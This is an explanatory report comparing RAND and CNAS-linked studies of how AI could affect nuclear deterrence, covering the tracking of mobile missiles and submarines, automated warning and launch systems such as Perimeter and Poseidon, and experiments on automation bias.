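# RAND and CNAS analyses of how AI could affect nuclear stability

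## The two studies and what they mean by nuclear stability

Nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war with one another partly because each expects an attack to provoke devastating retaliation. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken or strengthen that expectation by changing what governments can see of each other's weapons and how quickly they have to decide. Two American studies from the late 2010s examine which is more likely.

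The earlier study is from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) examined how AI might stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040. They concluded that AI has significant potential to undermine deterrence by then. A government's belief that its weapons have become easy to find would be enough, even if no machine fired anything. They also think that mature systems, which would make fewer errors than people, could eventually lower the risk. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) examined how automation affects nuclear forces and the conventional forces around them. They did not commit to a net effect, but they called the potential risks large and expect the states most worried about their arsenals to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

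### What deterrence depends on

Both studies start from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side could destroy the other's society even after absorbing an all-out nuclear attack. MAD depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after such an attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in 1960 that the balance is stable only if neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's means of striking back.

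The threat to this arrangement is counterforce, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that military planners have long considered such attacks despite MAD. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable once warheads were accurate enough to hit them, so the nuclear powers turned to submarines and to mobile launchers, which are road or rail vehicles that carry and fire a missile and survive by moving.

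Submarines and mobile launchers are safe only while an attacker does not know where they are. If a rival gets better at finding them, the government that owns them cannot count on the rival not to attack, even if the rival has no intention of doing so. That government then has a reason to build more weapons, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses them. Geist called the result "itchier trigger fingers" in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018).

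MAD deterred a Soviet attack on the United States, but it also made people doubt that Washington would accept its own destruction to defend western Europe. The British defence minister Denis Healey reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to convince its allies, and Soviet leaders feared it was meant for a first strike. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) therefore give a nuclear force three jobs: deterring adversaries, assuring allies of protection, and reassuring adversaries that the weapons will not be used without provocation. These jobs often conflict, even when no government wants to attack.

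For Geist and Lohn, strategic stability exists when rival states have no strong incentive to provoke, escalate or strike first. They divide it by time scale:

- **First-strike stability** holds when no state can attack out of the blue without a serious fear of devastating retaliation.
- **Crisis stability** concerns confrontations already under way, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, and whether leaders can get through them without escalating.
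- **Arms race stability** holds over the years of peacetime competition, when neither side has a military inequality it could exploit.

A policy that helps with one of these can damage another. The best deterrent to a surprise attack is overwhelming, automatic retaliation from forces that would survive it. But Geist and Lohn call the same arrangement "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when leaders are under pressure not to back down and are moving nuclear forces around as signals. A false alarm or a misread manoeuvre could then set off the retaliation. The argument continues in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which weighs a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin for an automated, AI-based American response system against the Cold War record of false warnings.

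Russia's missile programme is an example of this trade-off, if Geist and Lohn read it correctly. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but it has since put money into a new heavy silo missile, the Sarmat. They infer that Russian leaders lost confidence in the mobile launchers and now plan to fire during an attack, before the silos are destroyed. That would make retaliation more certain, but it would also add pressure to launch first in a crisis and raise the chance of an accidental launch.

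Technology can weaken arms race stability even if it never works, as happened with missile defence, or if it is aimed at another country. For example, the United States would like to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, but Russia and China fear that the same tools would eventually threaten their own. Most of the theory of nuclear stability was developed for a contest between two sides. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, in several overlapping rivalries, and Geist and Lohn concede that much of the theory for that situation has yet to be written.

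### How RAND gathered its evidence

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. The first, in Santa Monica on 1 May, had 16 participants, many of them RAND's own researchers on nuclear weapons or AI. The organisers assumed that the future political order was easier to predict than the future of AI, so they began with politics and handed out four scenarios:

- the New START arms treaty collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic nuclear weapons by the early 2030s;
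- China builds up to parity with the United States and Russia;
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and succeeds;
- a collapsing North Korean regime strikes South Korea, Japan and China.

Participants specified each side's weapons and sensors and looked for places where a nuclear state might want AI. They assumed the weapons of 2040 would resemble those already being developed, since militaries buy weapons slowly and AI develops faster. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably destabilise a future standoff, though they also supposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

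The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, brought in more people from AI. Of its 19 participants, seven identified their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. Participants disagreed about whether AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on networks that learn to generate convincing fakes, answered that states could use such methods to hide their launchers.

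The last workshop met in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Its 15 participants included officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. The organisers asked them how they would deal with the problems the earlier groups had raised. The participants suggested countering an enemy's tracking system by attacking its sensors and communications rather than its AI. Most doubted that arms control for AI itself was feasible or desirable.

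Evidence of this kind can show the range of informed opinion and the reasons behind it, but not probabilities. According to RAND's abstract, which the technology site OODA Loop reproduces, the study "characterizes the range of expert opinions". Geist and Lohn do not name the participants, of whom there were at most fifty, say how many held each view, or estimate the chance of war. They add that the AI engineers were probably more interested in safety than is typical of their field, so the view that AI will change little may have had too few defenders. The starting point also limits the findings, because a group given scenarios in which conflict has already sharpened can say what AI might do in a standoff but learns nothing about how likely the standoff is.

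### Possible futures for AI, and three camps

Geist and Lohn describe four schools of thought about AI progress. One expects a plateau once current techniques mature. Another expects steady progress, with unremarkable monthly gains that add up to astonishing change over two decades. A third expects a "limited breakout", a sudden jump that still leaves machines worse than people in some respects, for instance because hardware limits how far software can improve by rewriting itself. The last expects superintelligence, meaning machines so capable that humans have no hope of matching them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the last stage of progress to superintelligence might take hours or minutes.

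Geist and Lohn treat the incremental and breakout cases as one in their nuclear analysis. In both, machines far exceed people at some hard tasks, but machines and people still make mistakes, and the risk comes from those mistakes. Geist and Lohn then sort the experts into three camps.

| Camp | Stalled AI | Powerful but fallible AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | Even very good AI would lack the data and find the problems too hard | Will probably never exist, though it would be less dangerous than people if it did |
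| Alarmists | Unlikely | Rivals would take fright even at a system that hardly functions, and it might break down when needed | Bound to come one day, and would probably wipe out humanity |
| Subversionists | No position | Adversaries could make AI fail, which might be catastrophic or might be reassuring | Resists both subversion and human control |

The Complacents tended to focus more on technology than on strategy. They doubted that AI could ever gather enough data or tell real launchers from decoys. Some regarded judgments about nuclear escalation as "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine able to outperform people at everything could outperform them at this task.

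Alarmists thought AI would expose existing forces or upset the balance enough to cause grave concern, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few participants had worked with earlier military algorithms and were uneasy about how poorly they performed. Alarmists also argued that a tracking system is dangerous as soon as the other side believes it works.

Subversionists looked at how easily an adversary can make AI fail by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. This can either strengthen or weaken stability. A state confident that it can fool the tracking system may trust its hidden missiles again, but one confident that it can fool the warning system may be tempted to strike first.

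The arguments can be sorted into camps in other ways. The World Economic Forum article on the same workshops groups the worry about hacking and poisoned data with the technical sceptics' arguments, and its third camp is optimists who hope that a very reliable AI could one day help avert nuclear war.

Geist and Lohn concentrate on AI that is powerful but fallible, the case between stalled progress and superintelligence. They reason that a stall would change little, and that superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, so nuclear weapons would hardly matter. They also judged that most AI experts saw superintelligence as neither imminent nor inevitable. Their case for setting aside a stall is weaker than it looks, because they note that AI might advance considerably before it plateaus and so pose many of the same dangers.

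That weakness no longer matters, because AI did not stall. The study's examples of impressive AI were a program that had beaten the world champion at Go and plans for one that could play the video game StarCraft, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable than either. The study's other exclusion is harder to justify now. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND co-commissioned, starts from the premise that humanity is approaching the capacity to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI.

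AGI need not be superintelligence, and much of the progress towards it may still fall within the study's middle case. But "save or destroy" skips the period in which very capable machines exist and frightened governments still hold nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani asked whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Better AI does not make that question trivial. Lohn's later paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), uses a finer scale, grading AI advances in five steps from the status quo to "limit-breaking".

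It is also less safe to assume that the weapons of 2040 will look familiar. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, leading to capabilities by 2040 that military planners do not expect until much later. The scenario is a thought experiment, but the first workshop's assumption excluded it.

### The 2019 paper

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* is a working paper posted on the preprint server arXiv in December 2019. It was written by Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania; Paul Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; and Alexander Velez-Green, then a defence analyst. Scharre is the paper's main link to CNAS, and the three write that the views are their own. Scharre told Field (2019), in *As the US, China, and Russia build new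 nuclear weapons systems*, that they wanted to understand the stabilising effects of automation as well as the destabilising ones.

The Stanley Foundation convened a workshop for this paper too, in January 2018, but the participants discussed an early draft and did not supply the evidence. Horowitz and colleagues draw on the history of nuclear forces, accidents in aviation and air defence, and experiments on how people use automated systems. Their central claim is a theoretical expectation that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little to gain from automating more, while one that fears losing that capability may accept a greater risk of accidents in exchange for speed or survival.

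They apply this to three areas. One is nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or forbid nuclear use. Much of it is already automated, and they expect states to automate more.

Another use is delivery, with uncrewed drones or torpedoes carrying nuclear weapons. A government might want these to stay on patrol longer or to get past enemy defences. A regime afraid of a coup might want them because a few trusted people could control the whole force. But someone could hack these craft, or their operators could lose control of them. An early example is Status-6, Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone, which Geist and Lohn discuss at the start of their study. They think Moscow probably conceived it as a last-ditch means of retaliation, though Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

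The remaining area is conventional forces. Automating them might help find nuclear launchers, make a war move faster than people can make decisions, or give one side such an advantage that the other resorts to nuclear threats. It might also narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, so that the weaker side would need those threats less.

This study distinguishes several ways a conflict can grow without either side choosing nuclear war. Accidental escalation comes from something a state did not intend, such as a malfunction. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that the state does not realize crosses an adversary's red line. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes the other two, for example by hacking one side's autonomous weapon and redirecting it.

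The paper also separates two kinds of system. Rule-based systems follow if-then instructions that people have written. Airliners, nuclear power plants and nuclear forces have used them for decades. They are reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data. An adversary can fool them with doctored inputs or corrupt their training data, and they sometimes learn something their designers never intended. In 2019 the authors judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and thought cautious bureaucracies unlikely to adopt it early. The two-way split is now rather coarse, since CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists classification models, predictive models and generative AI among the military uses of AI.

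Horowitz and colleagues use "autonomous system" to mean a rule-based one unless they say otherwise. Geist and Lohn use "AI" to mean recent and future advances, and a note in their study excludes techniques with a long history of use. So the two studies often agree about the danger but describe different kinds of systems. Evidence about a Soviet-era warning computer is therefore more directly relevant to the 2019 paper than to RAND's forecast for 2040.

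## Finding and striking mobile missiles and submarines

To disarm an enemy that hides its nuclear weapons, an attacker has to complete a chain of tasks, and AI helps with some of them much more than others. In peacetime the attacker has to learn where the enemy keeps its launchers and which roads they use. Once the launchers disperse, it has to:

1. detect possible launchers by sweeping a large area with sensors;
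2. identify them by looking closely enough to rule out lorries and decoys;
3. track them as they move;
4. deliver a weapon before they get away;
5. do this for every launcher at once, because a few survivors may be enough to retaliate.

AI is most useful for detecting, identifying and tracking targets. Picking a launcher out of sensor data means finding a weak signal in a lot of noise, and the forum post *ai and isr* calls machine learning "unusually good" at this. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that algorithms could merge data from many sources fast enough to follow launchers in nearly real time.

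Geist and Lohn recount that in the late 1980s, before modern AI, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use rule-based software to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles. B-2 bomber crews would have carried out the plans.

Hitting every launcher at once is hard because small error rates add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and that the chances are independent. The attacker would destroy all of them about 60 per cent of the time if there were 10 launchers, but only about 8 per cent of the time if there were 50. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, at least one of the 50 would survive in roughly two attempts out of five. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a trick that fools the recognition software at one launcher may also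 fool it at all the others.

### How far a launcher can drive

Geist and Lohn use a RAND model to illustrate the delivery problem. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is when it fires a missile at it, the launcher can move before the missile lands. With a ten-minute flight, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads, both carried on American submarine missiles, to cover the area one launcher could reach. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use those is much more credible.

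The model comes from unpublished research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers of RAND, so outsiders cannot check what it assumes about a launcher's speed or how much blast it can withstand. But simple arithmetic, separate from the model, shows why time matters so much. For a launcher driving at 30 km/h:

| Minutes since the attacker last knew its position | Farthest it could be | Area it could be in |
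|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 3 square km |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 square km |
| 24 | 12 km | 452 square km |

The area grows with the square of the time. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so these are upper limits.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on RAND's warhead numbers. Three equal circles can cover a larger one only if each has at least 87 per cent of its radius, while five circles need at least 61 per cent. For a launcher moving at 30 km/h, three W88s would each need a disabling radius of at least 4.3 km, and five W76s would each need at least 3 km. Both distances fall within the range of zero to 5 km that RAND plots, so its warhead numbers are at least plausible.

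RAND counts the minutes from when the weapon last received the target's position, which could be after launch. If a weapon received a new position eight minutes into a ten-minute flight, the target could be anywhere within 3 square kilometres instead of 79. AI could help to produce that update, but the weapon would also have to receive it and steer towards the new position. Geist and Lohn think that substantially reducing the number of weapons required would take extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of their flight.

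They see some hope for a verifiable agreement between rivals to keep the most worrying weapons a certain distance from the launchers, if those weapons are dangerous only at close range. Without one, a country that saw such forces gathering around it might decide it had to use its missiles or lose them. The attacker would feel rushed too, because it would have only minutes to strike.

The proposal has the advantage of restricting things that inspectors can see and count, which they cannot do with software. But Geist and Lohn do not name a distance, and choosing one would be awkward. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h covers about 27 km in two minutes and 133 km in ten. For a country as large as Russia or China, the most important weapons would be those already inside its borders or just off its coast, probably on stealthy aircraft or submarines, whose locations would be hard to verify. The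 agreement would also not restrict long-range ballistic missiles, so an attacker that knew where 100 launchers were could still cover them with 300 W88 warheads.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce*, by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), presents the best-known argument that technology is making nuclear forces more vulnerable. They begin with accuracy, estimating that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Their International Security policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the recent figure at about 90 per cent.

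Accuracy also makes it practical to aim several warheads at one silo. In the past, a warhead that missed and exploded near the ground would throw up a cloud of dust that could destroy any warhead that followed in the next 20 minutes or so. If warheads no longer miss, the attacker needs a second one only when the first has malfunctioned, in which case no explosion has raised a cloud. Lieber and Press also calculate that very small, very accurate weapons could destroy hardened sites with little fallout, which would remove one of a leader's reasons not to attack.

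Mobile missiles avoid accurate warheads by hiding, so an attacker needs sensors that can find them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press modelled a hunt for North Korean launchers with newer equipment. They assumed the launchers would wait in hardened shelters and drive out during a conflict.

Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, and better data processing now lets them detect moving vehicles. A satellite can scan a strip 150 km wide, and a launcher in the middle would need at least two hours to drive out of it. If the United States and its allies pooled their 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, the gap between useful passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

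Drones would fill some of the gaps. Four of them circling 80 km outside North Korea could watch 54 per cent of its roads; mountains and distance would hide the rest. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to fly towards a suspicious vehicle, could inspect 84 per cent. Together the two groups would cover 97 per cent. These percentages measure road coverage, not the chance of destroying a launcher. Keeping four stealthy drones in position would take at least 12 aircraft, not counting any lost to air defences.

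Lieber and Press expect North Korea and others to respond with jammers, decoys and anti-satellite weapons, but they think the hunters will usually have the advantage, because they tend to be richer and the other side has to defeat every kind of sensor at once. Many countermeasures also create a new weakness. For example, a launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to find but easier to cut off from its commanders.

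### Objections on land

Horowitz and colleagues objected in 2019 that the 24 minutes between satellite passes is long enough for a launcher to move and hide. Lieber and Press had already conceded that crews might dash from shelter to shelter between passes, but they thought the crews would have little margin for error and would need precise information about the satellites' orbits. Orbits are predictable, so getting that information looks like a small obstacle. The better defence of Lieber and Press's argument is that drones could watch the roads between passes. The drones would have to survive, though, which is much less likely over Russia or China than over North Korea.

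Later work supports the 2019 paper's objection about countermeasures. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites hunting mobile launchers. The simulations showed that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that are cheap or already available could still defeat the system. MacDonald concluded that current or future radar constellations were unlikely to damage strategic stability much. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) points out that one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view. A launcher crew can therefore escape the first mode by parking.

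Lieber and Press warn in a footnote against applying their North Korean results directly to China or Russia, which are larger and have bigger arsenals and more modern defences. They maintain that these two arsenals are also becoming more vulnerable, but more slowly. In an older study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) found that China's DF-31 missiles were not guaranteed to survive, given the size of the American arsenal, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously if China took simple countermeasures.

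People who think survivability is eroding can now point to recent wars. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers and Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which combined intelligence, unconventional operations and conventional force to reduce Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. It presents both as warnings for China. These cases show that a determined attacker can damage missile and bomber forces without nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about a disarming nuclear strike, because bombers at an airfield are not hidden and an attacker who only reduces a nuclear force still has to fear what is left.

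The cost objection may not last. In the blog essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that large surveillance constellations and space-based missile defences rely on known technology that is too expensive or slow to deploy at the necessary scale, and that AI-assisted research could change this. Missile defence would make it less necessary to hit every launcher. In the earlier example of 50 launchers and a 95 per cent success rate, two or three would survive on average, and the attacker might hope to shoot down the missiles they fired. But AI-assisted research would also help the side hiding its forces, and MacDonald's countermeasures were already cheap.

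In 2026, Horowitz still called it "unclear" whether AI-driven surveillance would undermine second-strike forces. He stresses the delay between finding mobile launchers and hitting them. An attacker has to pass the launchers' positions to its weapons and fire, and by then the launchers will have moved. He thinks that assuming simultaneous tracking and striking in real time puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies.

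### Submarines and the "transparent ocean"

History supports Lieber and Press's claim that submarines are not invulnerable. From the 1950s, the United States laid a growing network of underwater microphones, connected by cable to computers on shore that could pick out a submarine's faint noise. Aircraft and attack submarines then followed the submarines that the network detected. In some periods, American forces tracked every Soviet missile submarine on patrol from the time it left port until it returned.

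Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts this as evidence of how vulnerable submarines used to be. He points out that secrecy prevented Lieber and Press from using current data, so it remains uncertain how vulnerable submarines are today.

The idea of a "transparent ocean" is that underwater drones and many sensors, with AI interpreting the data, could make submarines easy to find everywhere. The US Navy has worked on part of this through Task Force Ocean, which Horowitz describes as an Office of Naval Research effort to build ocean datasets and train software by trial and error to track better than people do.

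In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues examined the requirements for finding and striking mobile missiles and submarines, and found problems with each. One requirement is sensor range. If a sensor could hear a quiet submarine from 10 km away, covering a million square kilometres of sea would take about 3,200 sensors, even with no overlap. At 1 km, it would take more than 300,000. These ranges are illustrative. AI can extend the range by picking out fainter sounds, so it helps most with this requirement.

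A navy could instead send drones to follow each submarine. A drone would have to keep up for weeks on a small power supply and stay quiet enough that the submarine does not notice it. It would also have to report what it finds. Radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, while sound travels farther but carries little data and can reveal the drone. If the drone surfaces to transmit, it may lose the submarine.

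Monitoring chokepoints could avoid some of these problems. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, and sensors could also monitor the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Horowitz replies that even chokepoints would need so many sensors that AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics. This seems the weakest of the objections, because the Cold War microphones sent their data to shore by cable rather than by underwater radio or acoustic links.

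Detecting a submarine at a chokepoint reveals its location only briefly. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be 240 km away a day later, somewhere in an area of about 180,000 square km. To keep track of it, a navy would have to start following it immediately and never lose it. Some submarines also don't have to pass a chokepoint. After the Soviet Union learned that the Americans were following its submarines, it built quieter ones with longer-range missiles, so that they could threaten the United States from protected waters near home.

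Since 2019, progress in AI has improved the interpretation of sensor data more than batteries or underwater communication. That could change if AI speeds up hardware research, as in OpenAI's undersea sensing scenario.

### When belief is enough

Both studies argue that a rival's belief in a tracking system can be destabilising by itself. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that works.

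Lieber and Press describe concealment as "fail deadly", because a hidden force can become completely vulnerable almost overnight without its owner knowing. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders did not learn that their submarines were vulnerable until the late 1960s, and they then spent more than a decade on countermeasures. Their behaviour changed only when they discovered the vulnerability, so a convincing false report might have had much the same effect.

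But the Soviet Union adapted its forces rather than attacking. Russia's later return to silo missiles, which Geist and Lohn attribute to doubts about its mobile ones, was also a peacetime change. Ludvik adds that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers, but that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in such an attack. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. So there is good evidence that fear of exposure drives arms competition, but much less that it leads states to strike first. The historical cases are few, however, and a government that believed it had only minutes to act might behave differently from one with a decade to redesign its submarines.

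Horowitz expects new technologies to go through a period of hype, when people overestimate them. An attacker who made this mistake might launch a strike that failed. But an attacker has strong reasons to doubt its own system, since it has to succeed against every launcher while the enemy is trying to hide them. Horowitz thinks the risk of failure would make most attackers hesitate.

The defender cannot test the attacker's system, and the attacker cannot easily prove it is poor without revealing how its sensors work. Defending planners who assume the worst will therefore tend to overestimate it. This makes Geist and Lohn's suggestion about nearly effective systems more plausible for the defender than for the attacker. A defender that still has most of its missiles, but expects to lose them soon, has the means and a motive to act early. It might also automate its forces to respond faster.

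## Automation in warning, advice and launch

Horowitz and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the states most afraid of losing their nuclear forces would accept the riskiest automation. A government that expects to lose its leaders or missiles within minutes may think it has no time to check a warning before it retaliates, unlike one that trusts its weapons to survive.

Horowitz still held this view in 2026. He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be tempted to automate, but he calls that an empirical question for the years ahead. Most of the evidence so far comes from Russia.

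### Perimeter and Poseidon

Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, they reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would have fired the surviving missiles if it could not contact the political leadership. They seem to have chosen Perimeter instead, which left the last step to a person. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe how it reportedly worked once someone had activated it:

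1. A network of sensors looked for signs of a nuclear attack.
2. If the sensors found them, the system waited a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
3. If no signal came, it bypassed the normal chain of command and gave launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

Accounts differ on the details and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. Senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

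The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a deterrent normally works only if the enemy knows about it. One likely reason is that the system was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation was guaranteed, they could take longer to assess an ambiguous warning, whether or not Washington knew about the system. Publicity would also have encouraged the Americans to look for ways to disable the system.

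Perimeter only partly fits the 2019 prediction. Fear led the Soviet Union to automate, but its leaders apparently refused to automate the final decision. The system eased the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, but if its sensors and communications had failed at the same time, it could have given authority over nuclear weapons to a junior officer with no one to consult.

Poseidon, the Russian undersea drone formerly called Status-6, is the other main example. In 2015, Russian television showed a slide that listed its range as up to 10,000 km and its speed as up to 185 km/h. Geist and Lohn suggest a speed of about 100 km/h, at which it would take just over four days to travel 10,000 km. That is too slow to be well suited to a surprise attack from Russian waters, but Poseidon could still retaliate after an American strike, and it would avoid missile defences by travelling underwater.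 Russian leaders doubt that their other forces could survive an American attack and get through those defences, which is the fear behind the prediction.

Depp and Scharre worry that Russia could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol. Unlike a missile, a drone can be sent out and return without attacking, so its owner has to trust its software and communications the whole time it is away. In 2011 the United States lost contact with a stealth drone over Afghanistan, and it ended up in Iran's possession. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. American officers have been reluctant to put nuclear weapons on drones. General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

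The contrast between Russia and the United States supports the prediction only weakly. Horowitz and colleagues already knew about Perimeter and Poseidon when they wrote in 2019, so neither is an independent test. Russia is also an autocracy, and Horowitz thinks autocrats have a separate reason to automate because they distrust their own soldiers. Perimeter seems to have come more from fear of attack than from distrust, since it would have handed launch authority to a junior officer. An insecure democracy that automated heavily, or a secure autocracy that did not, would be better evidence.

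### Wars too fast for leaders

Conventional war could create the same insecurity. Militaries want AI partly to act faster than an opponent can respond. Horowitz argues that a government might then fear losing a war, or its leaders, before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack) or pre-delegation (authorising lower-level commanders in advance to launch). Leaders in a hurry are also more likely to rely on intuitive judgments.

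Some parts of war have already become faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps identify targets. Twenty people using it achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders, in minutes, information that used to take hours or days.

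An army that finds targets faster will not necessarily defeat a nuclear power faster, because it still has to move and supply its forces. Horowitz points out that nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, so the prospect of losing quickly would not be new to them. He sees a complication where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a purely conventional attack could then put the nuclear forces at risk.

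### Automation bias

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to reject the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept it over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. In the best-known case of someone resisting this bias, a Soviet early-warning system indicated in 1983 that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the number was suspiciously small for a real attack, and ground radars had not detected any missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction.

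Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, because Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the warning. The case does show that a good check requires a second source of information and some idea of what a real attack would look like, both of which Petrov had. An officer who saw only an AI system's conclusion would have neither.

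In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, with people in the loop both times. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an error in an automated aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

A computer can also mislead people when the data it receives reflect their own assumptions. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack, and the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs of one. A computer program called VRYAN used such intelligence to assess the danger. The officers sent what Moscow had asked for, so the program's results seemed to confirm its users' fears. Better software would not have fixed this, because the bias came from how the information was selected.

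Rejecting a machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the computer system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

### Testing automation bias

In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily about 9,000 adults in nine countries deferred to machines. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten aircraft from partly hidden images, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had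 completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching depended on their background in the subject:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
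| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know almost nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better. The results for people who know a little support this conclusion, but those for the other two groups are harder to interpret. Rarely switching answers after advice could mean good judgment or a stubborn refusal to listen, and these figures combine good advice with bad. In practice, participants also got an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five right, hardly better than guessing, so accepting advice was often reasonable.

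Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the comparison group. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, while testing made little difference to how often the comparison group switched.

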